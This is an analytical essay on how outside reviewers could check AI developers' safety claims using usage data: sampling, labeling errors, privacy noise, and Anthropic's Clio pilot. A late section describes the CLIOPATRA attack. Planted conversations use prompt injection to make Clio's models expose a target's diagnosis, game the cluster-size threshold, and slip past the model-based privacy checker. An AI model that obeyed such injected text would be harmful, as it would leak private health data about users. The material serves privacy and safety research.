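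Suppose all 25 misses are among the million unflagged conversations that a score ranks as riskiest. To lower the ceiling for that million to 25, the reviewer needs 120,000 clean conversations rather than 12 million, which reduces the reading time from a hundred years to one.

The other 99 million conversations, which scored low, are the weak point. If the reviewer reads 130,000 of them and finds no violations, the upper bound on missed violations in that group alone is still about 2,300. Scoring reduces the number of conversations the reviewer needs to read only if the reviewer has grounds to believe that low-scoring conversations are safe. One way to check is to run known violations through the scoring system, though these may be easier to score correctly than unknown ones.

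Published savings are smaller than a hundredfold. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. The system selects posts in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score, and its samples contain 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. If that gain carried over in full, the 12 million would fall to between 1.1 and 2 million.

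The saving probably wouldn't carry over in full. Pinterest looks for all violations, including obvious ones, while the reviewer looks for those that the developer's classifier has scored as harmless. Wei and colleagues had a problem closer to the reviewer's, because they searched comments that a filter had let through. Sorting the comments by a second classifier's score reduced their labelling by up to half. A reduction of half would still leave the reviewer with 6 million conversations. Their violations were much more common than one in four million, so the saving in the invented case could be larger or smaller.

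Sampling by poor risk scores can do worse than sampling at random. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined risk scores with sorting into groups and got an estimate about nine times as efficient as random sampling on one image dataset. On a breast-cancer dataset, however, sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling. Reviewers would therefore benefit from using a score from a model other than the classifier under test and keeping part of the sample random.

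All this requires giving the reviewer transcripts, the scores for unflagged conversations and some control over how the sample is drawn. If the developer draws the sample alone, the reviewer has to trust what it says about each conversation's chance of being selected, and the developer could get a clean result every time by excluding conversations that would count against it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes tools for inspecting logs among the resources auditors should have, and suggests random sampling of logs as one way to find systems that a company hasn't shown them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) concerns audits of research rather than chats, but it also lets auditors choose what to examine, using risk metrics, random selection or both.

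Developers may hesitate to share the scores because a list of conversations that fell just below the threshold would help attackers more than ordinary transcripts would.

### When the labels are wrong

Twelve million conversations are too many for people to review, but an AI model could label them all. Pinterest's system uses one to label over a million items a day, at roughly a twentieth of the cost of human review. At that rate, it could label the hypothetical sample in under two weeks. A regulator may still not be convinced that a search for three violations justifies processing 12 million private chats.

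Labelling errors matter more as violations get rarer. Dobi and colleagues point out that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labelling model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items, about half of its detections are false. At the same error rate, labelling the 12 million conversations would produce 12,000 false alarms and about three real misses. One person could reread 12,000 conversations in five weeks, so the false alarms are manageable.

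The violations that the labelling model overlooks are a bigger problem, because nobody rereads the conversations it passes. If it catches 80% of violations, a clean result on 12 million conversations supports a ceiling of 31 violations instead of 25. If it catches 20%, the ceiling is 125. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges that check customer-transaction agents, found recall of around 20% and concluded that a near-zero violation rate from such a judge gives almost no information about the true rate. To set a ceiling, the reviewer needs to know how often the labelling model recognises a real violation. Measuring that requires a supply of real violations, which the reviewer lacked to begin with.

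A standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, corrects a measured rate for known labelling errors. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from the measured rate and divides the result by the difference between the model's recall and its false-alarm rate. In the invented case, a model with 80% recall would flag about 0.10002% of conversations if there were 25 misses and about 0.101% if there were 1,200. To tell the two apart, the reviewer would have to know the false-alarm rate to within about 1% of its value. Confirming the 25 would require knowing it far more precisely. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judging model is weak.

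### What thresholds and noise remove

Now suppose the developer gives the reviewer no transcripts, only counts for groups of similar conversations. To protect users, it releases nothing about a group with fewer than 100 accounts. The 500 violating conversations come from 40 accounts, so the developer withholds the whole group, including the 475 that the classifier caught.

The reviewer could ask for several months of data at once. If the violators open new accounts every month, the group reaches 120 accounts in three months and reappears. But if the 25 misses come from five accounts a month, the group takes 20 months to reach the threshold, and the developer has probably replaced the model by then. Lowering the threshold would help the reviewer but expose other users. Small groups are the easiest to identify, and the same threshold applies to 40 people with a rare illness and 40 people asking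 about nerve agents.

The developer could drop the threshold and add random noise to the count instead. Under differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change what is released, the amount of noise depends on the most that a single user can add to the count and on epsilon, which sets how strict the protection is. A smaller epsilon requires more noise. If each user may contribute up to 50 conversations and epsilon is 1, the usual method draws noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 50 ÷ 1 and a standard deviation of 50 × √2, or about 71 conversations.

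That is nearly three times the number of misses. The true count of 25 could easily come out as 96 or −46, and the noise is larger than the count about 61% of the time.

The reviewer would still learn more from a noisy count like this than from the 250,000 transcripts. The noisy count is within 150 of the true count 95% of the time, so a released figure of 25 would mean at most 175 misses and a recall of at least 73%. But the developer can only add noise to a count of all the misses if it has found them all, and it would presumably have flagged any it could find. More realistically, it would add the noise to a count of the misses in a sample of 12 million, which would be about three. Scaling that count up to the full month multiplies the noise by eight, to a standard deviation of about 590.

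The reviewer can reduce the noise by asking for a count of accounts instead of conversations. Each user then adds at most one to the count, so the standard deviation falls to 1.4 and the 40 violating accounts are easy to detect. But an account with one violating conversation counts the same as an account with 50.

### Common behaviour is much easier

The same invented month can easily support other claims. Suppose 10% of its conversations concern health, 150,000 mention suicide, and 9% of those that mention suicide get a poor answer.

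| What the claim is about | Conversations in the month | Expected in 250,000 random ones | With a threshold of 100 accounts | Noise (71) compared with the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about health | 10 million | 25,000 | Visible | 0.0007% |
| Poor answers about suicide | 13,500 | 34 | Visible | 0.5% |
| Serious violations | 500 | 1 | Hidden | 14% |
| Violations the classifier missed | 25 | 0.06 | Hidden | About 280% |

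The sample that could not test the classifier's recall would still contain about 375 conversations that mention suicide, enough to estimate the share of poor answers to within three percentage points if the reviewer can judge the answers reliably. So sample size is not a good reason for a developer to refuse to let anyone check how its model treats people in distress.

The difficulty returns with small subgroups. If one in a hundred of those conversations is in Dutch, the sample contains about four Dutch conversations. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) reports that assessing a group that makes up 5% of users takes 20 times as much data as assessing the whole population. Its proofs concern calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy), but the reason is the same in both cases, because a random sample contains few members of a small group.

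Finding a common problem doesn't require reading more conversations on a bigger service. *IMMACULATE* (2026) considers a company that secretly runs something other than the model it promised on 10% of requests. Even if checking one of those requests has only a 1% chance of exposing the cheating, checking about 3,000 randomly chosen requests gives a 95% chance of catching it, whether the service handles a million requests a day or a billion.

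### Whether other access can replace the data

Some evidence about rare failures comes from testing the model directly, without user data. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer and used the most dangerous queries to forecast failures across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found queries that produce a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. To study such answers with fewer attempts, it generates them with a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference between the two versions, much as risk-weighted sampling does.

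With these methods, a reviewer can learn how a model responds to a given request but not how many users make it. Kaur shows that a clean result on test prompts doesn't establish an upper limit on harm in real use unless the tester can link the test prompts to real ones. Making that link would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure how far one resource can replace another. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access to a model's inner workings, their number of queries and their size. More queries and larger auditors helped most in estimating whether a model treats two groups differently, while access to the model's inner workings added little.

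For detecting lies by language models, inside access mattered more than the number of transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, auditors with 3,000 transcripts and no inside access scored 0.90, while those with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer scored 0.92. With both 3,000 transcripts and the layer, they scored 0.98. But even with the most data and full access, auditors averaged 0.67 on new kinds of lies, compared with 0.99 on the kind they had trained on.

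Goyal and colleagues name deployment logs as another resource to study but didn't test them. Their remaining experiment most closely resembles the situation of a reviewer who depends on a developer's own sample. The auditor had to detect when a developer had swapped a model's real response for its response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the model's final yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, no matter how many predictions they received.

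## Summaries made by a language model in place of transcripts

A developer that won't let a reviewer read private chats can have a language model read them and give the reviewer only the model's descriptions of groups of similar chats. Anthropic built such a system in 2024, called Clio and since renamed Anthropic Insights. In 2026 it ran the system for three outside research groups, whose studies it believes are the first public, independent ones of an AI company's own usage data.

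### From one chat to a cluster

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the original system in enough detail to follow a conversation through it, such as that of the Belgian pharmacist who told a chatbot that she had stopped taking her lithium and that her sister Anke had noticed.

A small model (Claude 3 Haiku, in 2024) reads the chat and answers a fixed list of questions about it, which Anthropic calls *facets*. Some answers are numbers or choices from a list, such as how concerning the chat is on a scale of 1 to 5. For open questions, such as what the user wanted, the instructions limit the answer to two sentences and forbid names and other proper nouns. For the pharmacist's chat, the answer might be "The user asked for help with sleeplessness after stopping a psychiatric medication." This leaves out Anke and the town. It also leaves out the chatbot's reply, because the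 question was only about what the user wanted.

Another program turns that sentence into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers chosen so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called *k-means* then sorts the embeddings into *k* clusters. It places *k* centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Anthropic keeps *k* secret because people running many fake accounts could use it to estimate how much activity would escape notice.

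The system drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. A larger model then names and describes each remaining cluster. It uses a sample of 50 summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 closest from outside, so that the description distinguishes the cluster from similar ones. Finally, a model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description contains private information. The analyst sees a title, a short description and some counts for each cluster, arranged in a hierarchy from broad categories to narrow ones.

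Tamkin and colleagues estimate that all this costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations. At that price, processing the 250,000 conversations that would take one person two years to read would cost about $122.

### What the accuracy and privacy tests covered

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 chats on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 chats about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness, which also made the test chats worse, and partly to overlap between the harmful categories. The 84% figure is still the better starting point for a safety reviewer, though real chats are probably messier than either set.

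Staff also checked real conversations by hand and judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. The main failure occurred in long chats on several subjects, where the summary left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. In a separate check of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly belong in their cluster.

These tests mostly concern conversation topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns against citing the published accuracy figures for clusters that judge the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, because the 2024 tests didn't cover such clusters. Most safety claims are about behaviour. Clio can probably detect that the pharmacist asked about sleep and medication, but there is no comparable evidence that it can detect whether the reply was dangerous.

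The concern scores are a partial exception. On the same 200 conversations, the model's scores and the staff's had a rank correlation of 0.84, so the order of the chats from harmless to alarming was similar. The cutoff for a harmless chat could still differ between the two sets of scores.

The privacy test also relied on a model, which found private information in about 10% of raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the final cluster descriptions. Tamkin and colleagues report auditing 5,000 conversations, though a table in the same paper lists 25,000. They first tested the model on 1,237 examples, and it was right on 98% of them. The examples it was supposed to reject were real cluster descriptions with invented private details inserted. An inserted name or address is probably easier to spot than harmless facts that together identify one person.

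Formal guarantees such as differential privacy are hard to apply to free text, so privacy depends on several imperfect layers of protection. Researchers have since published Cliopatra, an attack on this design. A team at Imperial College London tried to re-identify users from the 2026 pilot's data and could not.

### How Anthropic's own safety staff use it

Anthropic's safety staff work with a less restricted version of the tool than the outside researchers got.

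| | Anthropic's safety staff | Outside researchers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cluster size | None | Yes |
| Privacy check on cluster descriptions | No | Automated, then manual |
| Tracing a cluster to accounts | Yes | No |
| Reading the conversations | A few authorised staff | Nobody |
| Business customers | Some API traffic | None |
| Follow-up runs on Claude data | Yes | No |

The ability to trace accounts has led to bans. Clio once grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but when staff looked into the accounts, they found a coordinated spam operation and removed it. An outside researcher who saw the same cluster would have learned only that many people wanted help with keywords. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the company's shorter description of the system, adds that the company doesn't act against accounts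 automatically based on a cluster.

Staff also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. They took 500,000 random Claude.ai conversations from two weeks in late 2024 and had a model give each one a concern score. They then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so the concern scores account for roughly half (0.71²) of the variation in flag rates between clusters.

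Staff then reviewed the clusters where the two disagreed. The classifiers had flagged too many job-seekers' résumés, some ordinary programming questions about security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed sexually explicit text that users asked to have translated. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

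The 60% and 31% figures may differ from true recall, because some conversations in those clusters may have broken no rule and the only standard of truth was another model's score. Claude may also have refused some of the requests the classifiers let through. Still, this random sample of real traffic comes closer to a test of recall than a purpose-built set of hard cases does.

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent and is no use for finding rare misuse, such as one extreme case. Removing the minimum cluster size doesn't solve this. If 500 conversations in 100 million break a serious rule, a sample of 500,000 contains two or three of them, and k-means will put those in the nearest large cluster. A description of that cluster's common themes is unlikely to mention them.

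### The 2026 pilot

Anthropic chose three groups it already knew that had expertise it lacked: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Work began in February 2026.

Each group wrote its own research questions and turned them into a list of facets. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped with the wording. Anthropic says it assessed the proposals for legal risk but did not steer them based on how the findings might look. The groups then tried their facets on WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, where they could compare the model's answers with the text. After final changes and a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran each study on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford received results from Claude.ai chats, while METR's came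 from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and covered a period before and after a model release.

The samples excluded every Team, Enterprise and API customer. METR's sample also excluded people who hadn't agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. So the pilot covers no business traffic and can't show abuse through stolen company credentials.

No outside researcher saw a conversation. Anthropic's staff read every open-ended cluster before passing it on, and altered or removed some of them.

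| Study | Clusters altered or removed | Conversations affected |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures leave out one facet that Anthropic withdrew entirely, because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading clusters.

These shares are small, but the content Anthropic cut matters more than the amount. It passed on most clusters that described misuse, and redacted one only when it described how users had got round the safeguards. That is a reasonable precaution, but it removes the clusters that a reviewer of those safeguards would want to see first. Anthropic told each group which clusters it had changed and why.

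The groups had about 60 days to analyse the results and share a draft. Anthropic could review their work on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Otherwise the groups are free to publish, including findings inconvenient for Anthropic. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how the drafts described its system.

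These terms are good for a study of how people work with Claude, but someone testing a safety claim would want "confidential information" defined in advance, because a company could plausibly apply the label to the share of misuse that its classifiers catch. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team also kept the final say over what data to share. But Anthropic has published the exact results that the groups received, so anyone can check the groups' conclusions against the clusters. Readers still can't check whether the clusters match the chats.

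### What the three groups found

Only Stanford has published a full write-up. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (November 2026) reports that the human led the work in 72% of conversations, and that friction between user and model was common and not always bad. Anthropic says that over half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo, and that people were most likely to bring such tasks when they wanted professional guidance, especially on legal or financial questions. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves.

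Anthropic has described early results from the other two groups. The Oxford researchers found that users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, and pushed back more where it refused or disagreed. This is a correlation, and users' rudeness may also lead Claude to refuse. METR's preliminary results suggest that newer models save programmers more time than older ones. These results rely on Claude's estimates of how long each task would have taken without AI, which correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers.

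METR had already tried a similar method with access to the transcripts. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR technical staff. A model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task, and METR compared this with the time people spent. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, which the post treats as a soft upper limit on the real benefit. METR could check a doubtful estimate by reading the transcript or asking the colleague who did the work. It could do neither in the pilot, which covered nearly 50 times as many conversations.

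Without that check, some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories when Anthropic ran them on real users' conversations with Claude. WildChat contains more casual and creative chats than Claude's traffic does. Anthropic's own researchers avoid this problem by revising their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups couldn't revise theirs because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

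Researchers can check a model's labels without reading transcripts by comparing them with records that the software keeps automatically. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an internal study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, made this comparison. Over 90% of the sessions that the model had labelled as creating or modifying code showed code changes in those records. This confirms that the label was usually right when the model applied it, but the model may have missed other sessions that changed code. A safety reviewer could ask for the same comparison with records of blocked replies or suspended accounts.

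### Why a cluster's size isn't a rate of harm

If a reviewer asks the system what the assistant did wrong in each conversation, the model will report a fault in every one. In its guidance to the three groups, Anthropic warns that when a facet calls for a judgement, the model will supply one even if the chat gives no grounds for it. In Anthropic's made-up example, the facet is users' attitudes to running, and the model infers from a request for book recommendations that the user dislikes exercise. Anthropic strongly recommends against drawing conclusions about harm from such facets. The remedy is to offer "nothing notable" as an answer, or to run the question only on conversations that a separate classifier has flagged.

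The descriptions are also exaggerated. The model can describe legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer given without hedging as "overconfidence". A cluster's name tends to reflect its most worrying conversations, so the typical one is milder than the name suggests.

Anthropic benefits if readers discount the clusters that make Claude look bad, but the prompts that Tamkin and colleagues published support the warning. They include an instruction to the model that names which clearly describe harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred". This is sensible when safety staff are looking for leads, but it doesn't suit anyone trying to measure how common such behaviour is.

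The counts can be unreliable even when the cluster names are fair. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Small differences in wording can split one activity across several clusters, and the system sometimes merges clusters that are too small to release on their own. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. If the pharmacist had asked about a tax form before she mentioned the lithium, the chat might be counted only as a question about tax.

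Anthropic advises using multiple-choice facets to measure how common something is, and open-ended clusters to see what each category contains. This advice is sound, but multiple-choice answers about behaviour still need their own accuracy tests.

### OpenAI's fixed labels

In OpenAI's study, a model chose labels for messages from fixed lists and wrote no summaries. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations and took one message from each. A program first removed personal information. The model then read each message, with up to ten earlier ones for context, and labeled whether it was for work, which of 24 topics it concerned, whether the user was asking, doing or expressing, and which of 332 standard work activities it matched. No member of the research team read any messages.

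A label from a fixed list can't contain a stray detail about Anke, so this method reveals much less than written descriptions do. But it can't detect anything its designers left off the list. The pharmacist's message would probably go under "health, fitness, beauty, or self-care", which OpenAI reports under Practical Guidance, a broader category that also includes tutoring and creative ideas. The list has no topic for self-harm or misuse.

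The study's 100-user minimum applied to one analysis, which covered the occupations of about 130,000 users. It took place in a *data clean room*, a system that lets two parties compute joint statistics without seeing each other's records. The partner that controlled the job data approved only code whose results covered at least 100 users per group. If the sample contained 99 anaesthetists, they would be counted only in a broader group, such as medical professionals. Chatterji and colleagues also withheld work activities with fewer than 100 users.

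The exclusions are a bigger obstacle for a safety reviewer. The sample left out deleted conversations, users who had opted out of model training, users who gave their age as under 18, logged-out users, and accounts that OpenAI had banned or deactivated. That is fine for economics, but a study of misuse would miss the people OpenAI has already caught and some of the most vulnerable users.

The label closest to a safety judgement is *interaction quality*, which records whether the user's next message sounds satisfied. OpenAI published the prompts for its other labels but not for this one. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the study, OpenAI tested its labels on 149 WildChat conversations, and the human raters barely agreed with one another about quality. Their agreement score was 0.13, compared with 0.46 for topics, on a scale where 0 is chance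 and 1 is perfect agreement. When people disagree this much about which answers are good, a model's agreement with them is weak evidence that its labels are accurate.

OpenAI now publishes regular statistics of this kind under the name Signals. *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages sent on individual plans from July 2024 to September 2026, and excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The documentation for the first version describes a sample of 100,000 messages a month, with noise added to the statistics for differential privacy at an epsilon of 2. One message can affect at most 21 of the published breakdowns and count as at most 1.5 messages in each, so OpenAI sets the noise to hide a combined effect of 1.5 × √21, or about 6.87. The privacy guarantee covers single messages, so it is weaker for a person who has several in the sample.

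If OpenAI added a label for misuse, rounding would be an obstacle as well as noise. That first version rounds every share to three decimal places, so OpenAI's own estimate for harassment by GPT-5.4 Thinking, 466 violating outputs per million, would appear as 0.000.

Tamkin and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Microsoft researchers identified 25 broad categories of use in 80,000 conversations with Bing Copilot, the company's AI search engine. Google researchers have designed a system that, like Clio, summarizes groups of chats, but with a differential-privacy guarantee.

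### Which safety claims these methods could test

None of the three pilot studies set out to test a safety claim. The design would suit some claims better than others.

This method works best for claims about users in distress, because their conversations are fairly common. A reviewer could ask two multiple-choice questions: whether the user showed signs of suicidal thinking, and whether the reply followed agreed clinical advice. In the invented month used earlier, a random sample of 250,000 conversations contains 375 that mention suicide, and 34 of those get a poor answer. But the minimum group size applies to the sample, not to all traffic, so if the minimum were 100 accounts, the system would hide the group of poor answers from the reviewer.

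A larger sample would fix this. Clio can screen conversations with a yes-or-no question before it analyses them, as Anthropic did with chats about the 2024 US election. Screening 2.5 million conversations would yield about 3,750 that mention suicide, including nearly 340 with poor answers, for about $1,200 at the 2024 price. The reviewer might also recover a suppressed count by subtracting the acceptable replies from the total. Anthropic knows this is possible and doesn't regard it as a privacy harm unless it exposes somebody. It plans to raise the minimums substantially in future studies, so reviewers will need larger samples.

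They would also need to know whether the model can recognise a poor answer. Clinicians could write or collect a few hundred conversations, agree on which replies were acceptable, and have Anthropic run the same question on them. This would test judgements of behaviour, as Tamkin and colleagues' synthetic chats tested the identification of topics. The test would be especially important because a Claude model would be judging Claude's replies, and might overlook mistakes it would make itself.

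Conversations don't show what happened to the user afterwards, but Anthropic has started to collect some information of this kind. Its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) linked survey answers about work to how respondents used Claude, through the company's privacy-preserving system. A similar survey could ask people whether the chatbot's advice had helped, although those harmed most may be the least likely to reply.

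Reviewers could also check claims about widespread misuse, at least for consumer accounts. They could use a multiple-choice question with a "none of these" option to estimate how many people ask for spam, explicit fiction or help with cheating. The sample would have to include banned accounts, and the developer would have to say how many chats users had deleted before the sample was drawn.

To check claims about recall, a reviewer could ask for the comparison that Anthropic's staff made in 2024, with each cluster's size, average concern score and flag rate. These aggregate numbers could go through the same privacy checks as the pilot's results. They might show that a classifier misses most cases of a common violation, as they did with role-play, but they wouldn't reveal a handful of missed conversations about weapons, which are too few to form a cluster. If the developer removed every cluster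 that described a way round its safeguards, the reviewer would have to ask for those clusters' counts with the descriptions blanked out, so that the conversations were at least included in the total.

In each case, the developer draws the sample, runs the model and approves the results. It would help if an independent observer watched the sampling, which would not require reading any chats. But this would not help check a claim that no serious incident has occurred, because a single conversation could refute that claim and would never form its own cluster.

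## Attacks on published summaries and the cost of mathematical privacy guarantees

Someone who receives only cluster descriptions and counts can sometimes still work out what one person said. The simplest way is to subtract one published figure from another, as in the example of the sixth engineer's salary. If a developer reports that 212 Belgian users discussed stopping a psychiatric medication in May, and a second table gives 211 for all of Belgium except one small town, then one of those users was in that town. A neighbour who has noticed that the town's pharmacist isn't sleeping can guess who it was.

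Privacy researchers call this a *differencing attack*. An aggregation threshold doesn't prevent it, because both counts are well above any likely minimum and the developer checks each one separately. To rule the attack out, the developer would have to compare every new table with all the old ones. A hundred tables make 4,950 pairs, and some attacks combine more than two tables.

A single table can also reveal information it was meant to withhold. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The system withholds the third category because it is too small, but readers can infer that the one remaining conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic's view that a recovered count is harmless unless it exposes somebody is reasonable for frustration, but would be less so if the withheld category were "has a plan for suicide" and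 the cluster described people in a rare occupation.

Anthropic also argues that an attacker would gain little by combining its studies, since each has its own random sample and time window. It would reconsider if it ran several studies on one sample or followed users over time. Safety reviewers are likely to want both. A reviewer who gets an odd result will want to ask a follow-up question about the same sample, and one who suspects that a model reinforces delusions will want to follow users for months.

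Written descriptions can leak more than counts, especially if they quote users. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings in about 60% of 3,000 synthetic conversations. A program sorted the conversations into 54 clusters and described each by quoting examples from it. Of the 52 clusters that contained a planted string, 50 had descriptions that revealed one. Mehta then withheld clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and filtered the descriptions for identifying strings. This stopped all of these leaks and cut the number of published clusters by 41%. But the filter included patterns written to match the planted strings, so it was almost certain to catch them. It would have missed a description such as "a pharmacist whose sister has noticed", which could help identify someone without containing any such string.

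### How planted conversations expose a target

Clio doesn't quote users, but Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, found a way to make it reveal a user's diagnosis.

The attacker knows the target's age, gender and at least one symptom, perhaps from a friend or social media. He opens some accounts and holds conversations about a person who matches that description. Because Clio groups similar summaries, these planted conversations tend to land in the same cluster as the target's. They also contain text that Clio's models mistake for instructions (*prompt injection*), which causes the cluster's description to include any medical history in the cluster. The planted conversations contain none, so a diagnosis in the description must come from someone else's conversation.

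The attacker can also exploit the aggregation threshold, which is meant to hide small groups. If Clio drops clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, he can plant 49. Clio then releases the cluster only if the target's conversation joins the 49, so the attacker can tell from the cluster's presence or absence whether the conversation is there.

Annamalai and colleagues attacked their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live service. They ran it on 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, the public dataset that the pilot's researchers practised on, and added synthetic medical conversations as targets. They attacked 100 targets, one at a time, and the attacker chose from a list of 47 possible diseases. Given only a target's age, gender and one symptom, and nothing from Clio, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the right disease for 22% of targets.

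In the most careful version of the attack, the attacker answers only when a cluster description matches the target and names a disease:

| Models running the copy of Clio | Targets for whom the attacker gave an answer | Correct answers | Correct guesses about the same targets without Clio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% | 20.0% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% | 15.8% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% | 20.0% |
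| Claude | 17% | 100% | 23.5% |

The 65% in the paper's abstract comes from Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model family. Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for Claude, so 17% is the better guide to Anthropic's own system. The 17% is still a serious result because the attacker knew which answers to trust. All 17 of those answers were correct, which would be unlikely if their true success rate were below about 84%.

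The attack gets weaker as the dataset grows, because the planted conversations are less likely to end up with the target's. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the attacker got an answer for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The 2% represents only two of 100 targets, too few to establish how reliable the attack is at that size. The pilot's studies covered about 250,000 conversations each, so the share would probably be lower still.

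Clio's last automated defence is a model that checks cluster descriptions for private information. Annamalai and colleagues tested it separately on 163 descriptions from which the attacker had correctly read a disease. It passed all 163 and gave more than half of them its top privacy score. Using a stronger model didn't help. The checker's explanations correctly stated that the descriptions contained no names, that age and gender were common facts, and that the symptoms were generic, but the details in each description together pointed to one person.

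Human reviewers might catch a description that gives a patient's age and symptoms. Annamalai and colleagues therefore built a stealthier version of the attack, in which the description looks like a request for help with a research paper and names the disease. With Claude models, only about 15% of these descriptions mentioned the target's age, gender or symptoms, and the attacker got answers almost as often as before.

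The attack also recovered 56 of 100 passwords for software services. This test was easier than it sounds, because each target conversation included a request for the chatbot to reproduce the password exactly.

Although the point is debatable, Annamalai and colleagues are right to count a diagnosis without a name as a privacy failure, since Anthropic presents Clio as protecting users and not just their names. Clio's instructions forbid names, places and contact details but don't mention illnesses, and the summarising model left the disease in 49% of its summaries even before anyone attacked it. A stranger would learn nothing about the pharmacist from the sentence "a woman in her forties with poor sleep has bipolar disorder", but her employer, who knows her age and has seen her yawning, might learn a great deal.

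### The Imperial College audit and Anthropic's reply

The AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which mostly studies privacy from the attacker's side, audited the pilot's data for Anthropic. Anthropic gave the lab two weeks, the clusters it planned to publish and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more available. The lab could not re-identify any user. It did recognise one popular open-source tool, because many people had used it and a cluster description had picked up the tool's distinctive wording. Anthropic judged this harmless because it didn't point to any person or organisation, but plans to change how it generates descriptions and to run the lab's method itself on future releases.

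Anthropic also gave the lab a *threat model*, a document that sets out which attacks a system should withstand, and has since updated it. The current version lists four outcomes as harms: linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude, learning a sensitive fact about them, learning a sensitive fact about a small group such as a local congregation, and exposing an organisation's private plans. Anthropic assumes the attacker is a competent outsider who has public information and the best available AI, and who knows how Clio works. An attack can succeed without narrowing a cluster to one person. Anthropic says that narrowing it to twenty people would matter more if they were asking how to end a relationship than if they liked swimming.

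The audit is good evidence that the pilot's clusters don't identify anyone by accident, but it doesn't refute Cliopatra. The lab searched finished clusters for clues, while Cliopatra's attacker has to plant conversations before the developer draws the sample.

Anthropic considers planted conversations in its threat model and calls the attack possible but far too difficult for the reward. It publishes the dates of a sample only afterwards, so an attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing the study's dates or questions. The conversations would also have to be selected in the random sample, form a tight enough cluster, and pass both automated and human review.

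Random sampling is the strongest of these obstacles. In the hypothetical month of 100 million conversations, a study of 250,000 samples one in 400. An attacker would have to plant about 19,600 conversations to get 49 into the sample. A target with one relevant conversation would also have only a 1-in-400 chance of being sampled. If the attack worked 2% of the time when the target's conversation was sampled, it would succeed against that target about once in 20,000 attempts. Someone who discusses an illness every day would be more exposed.

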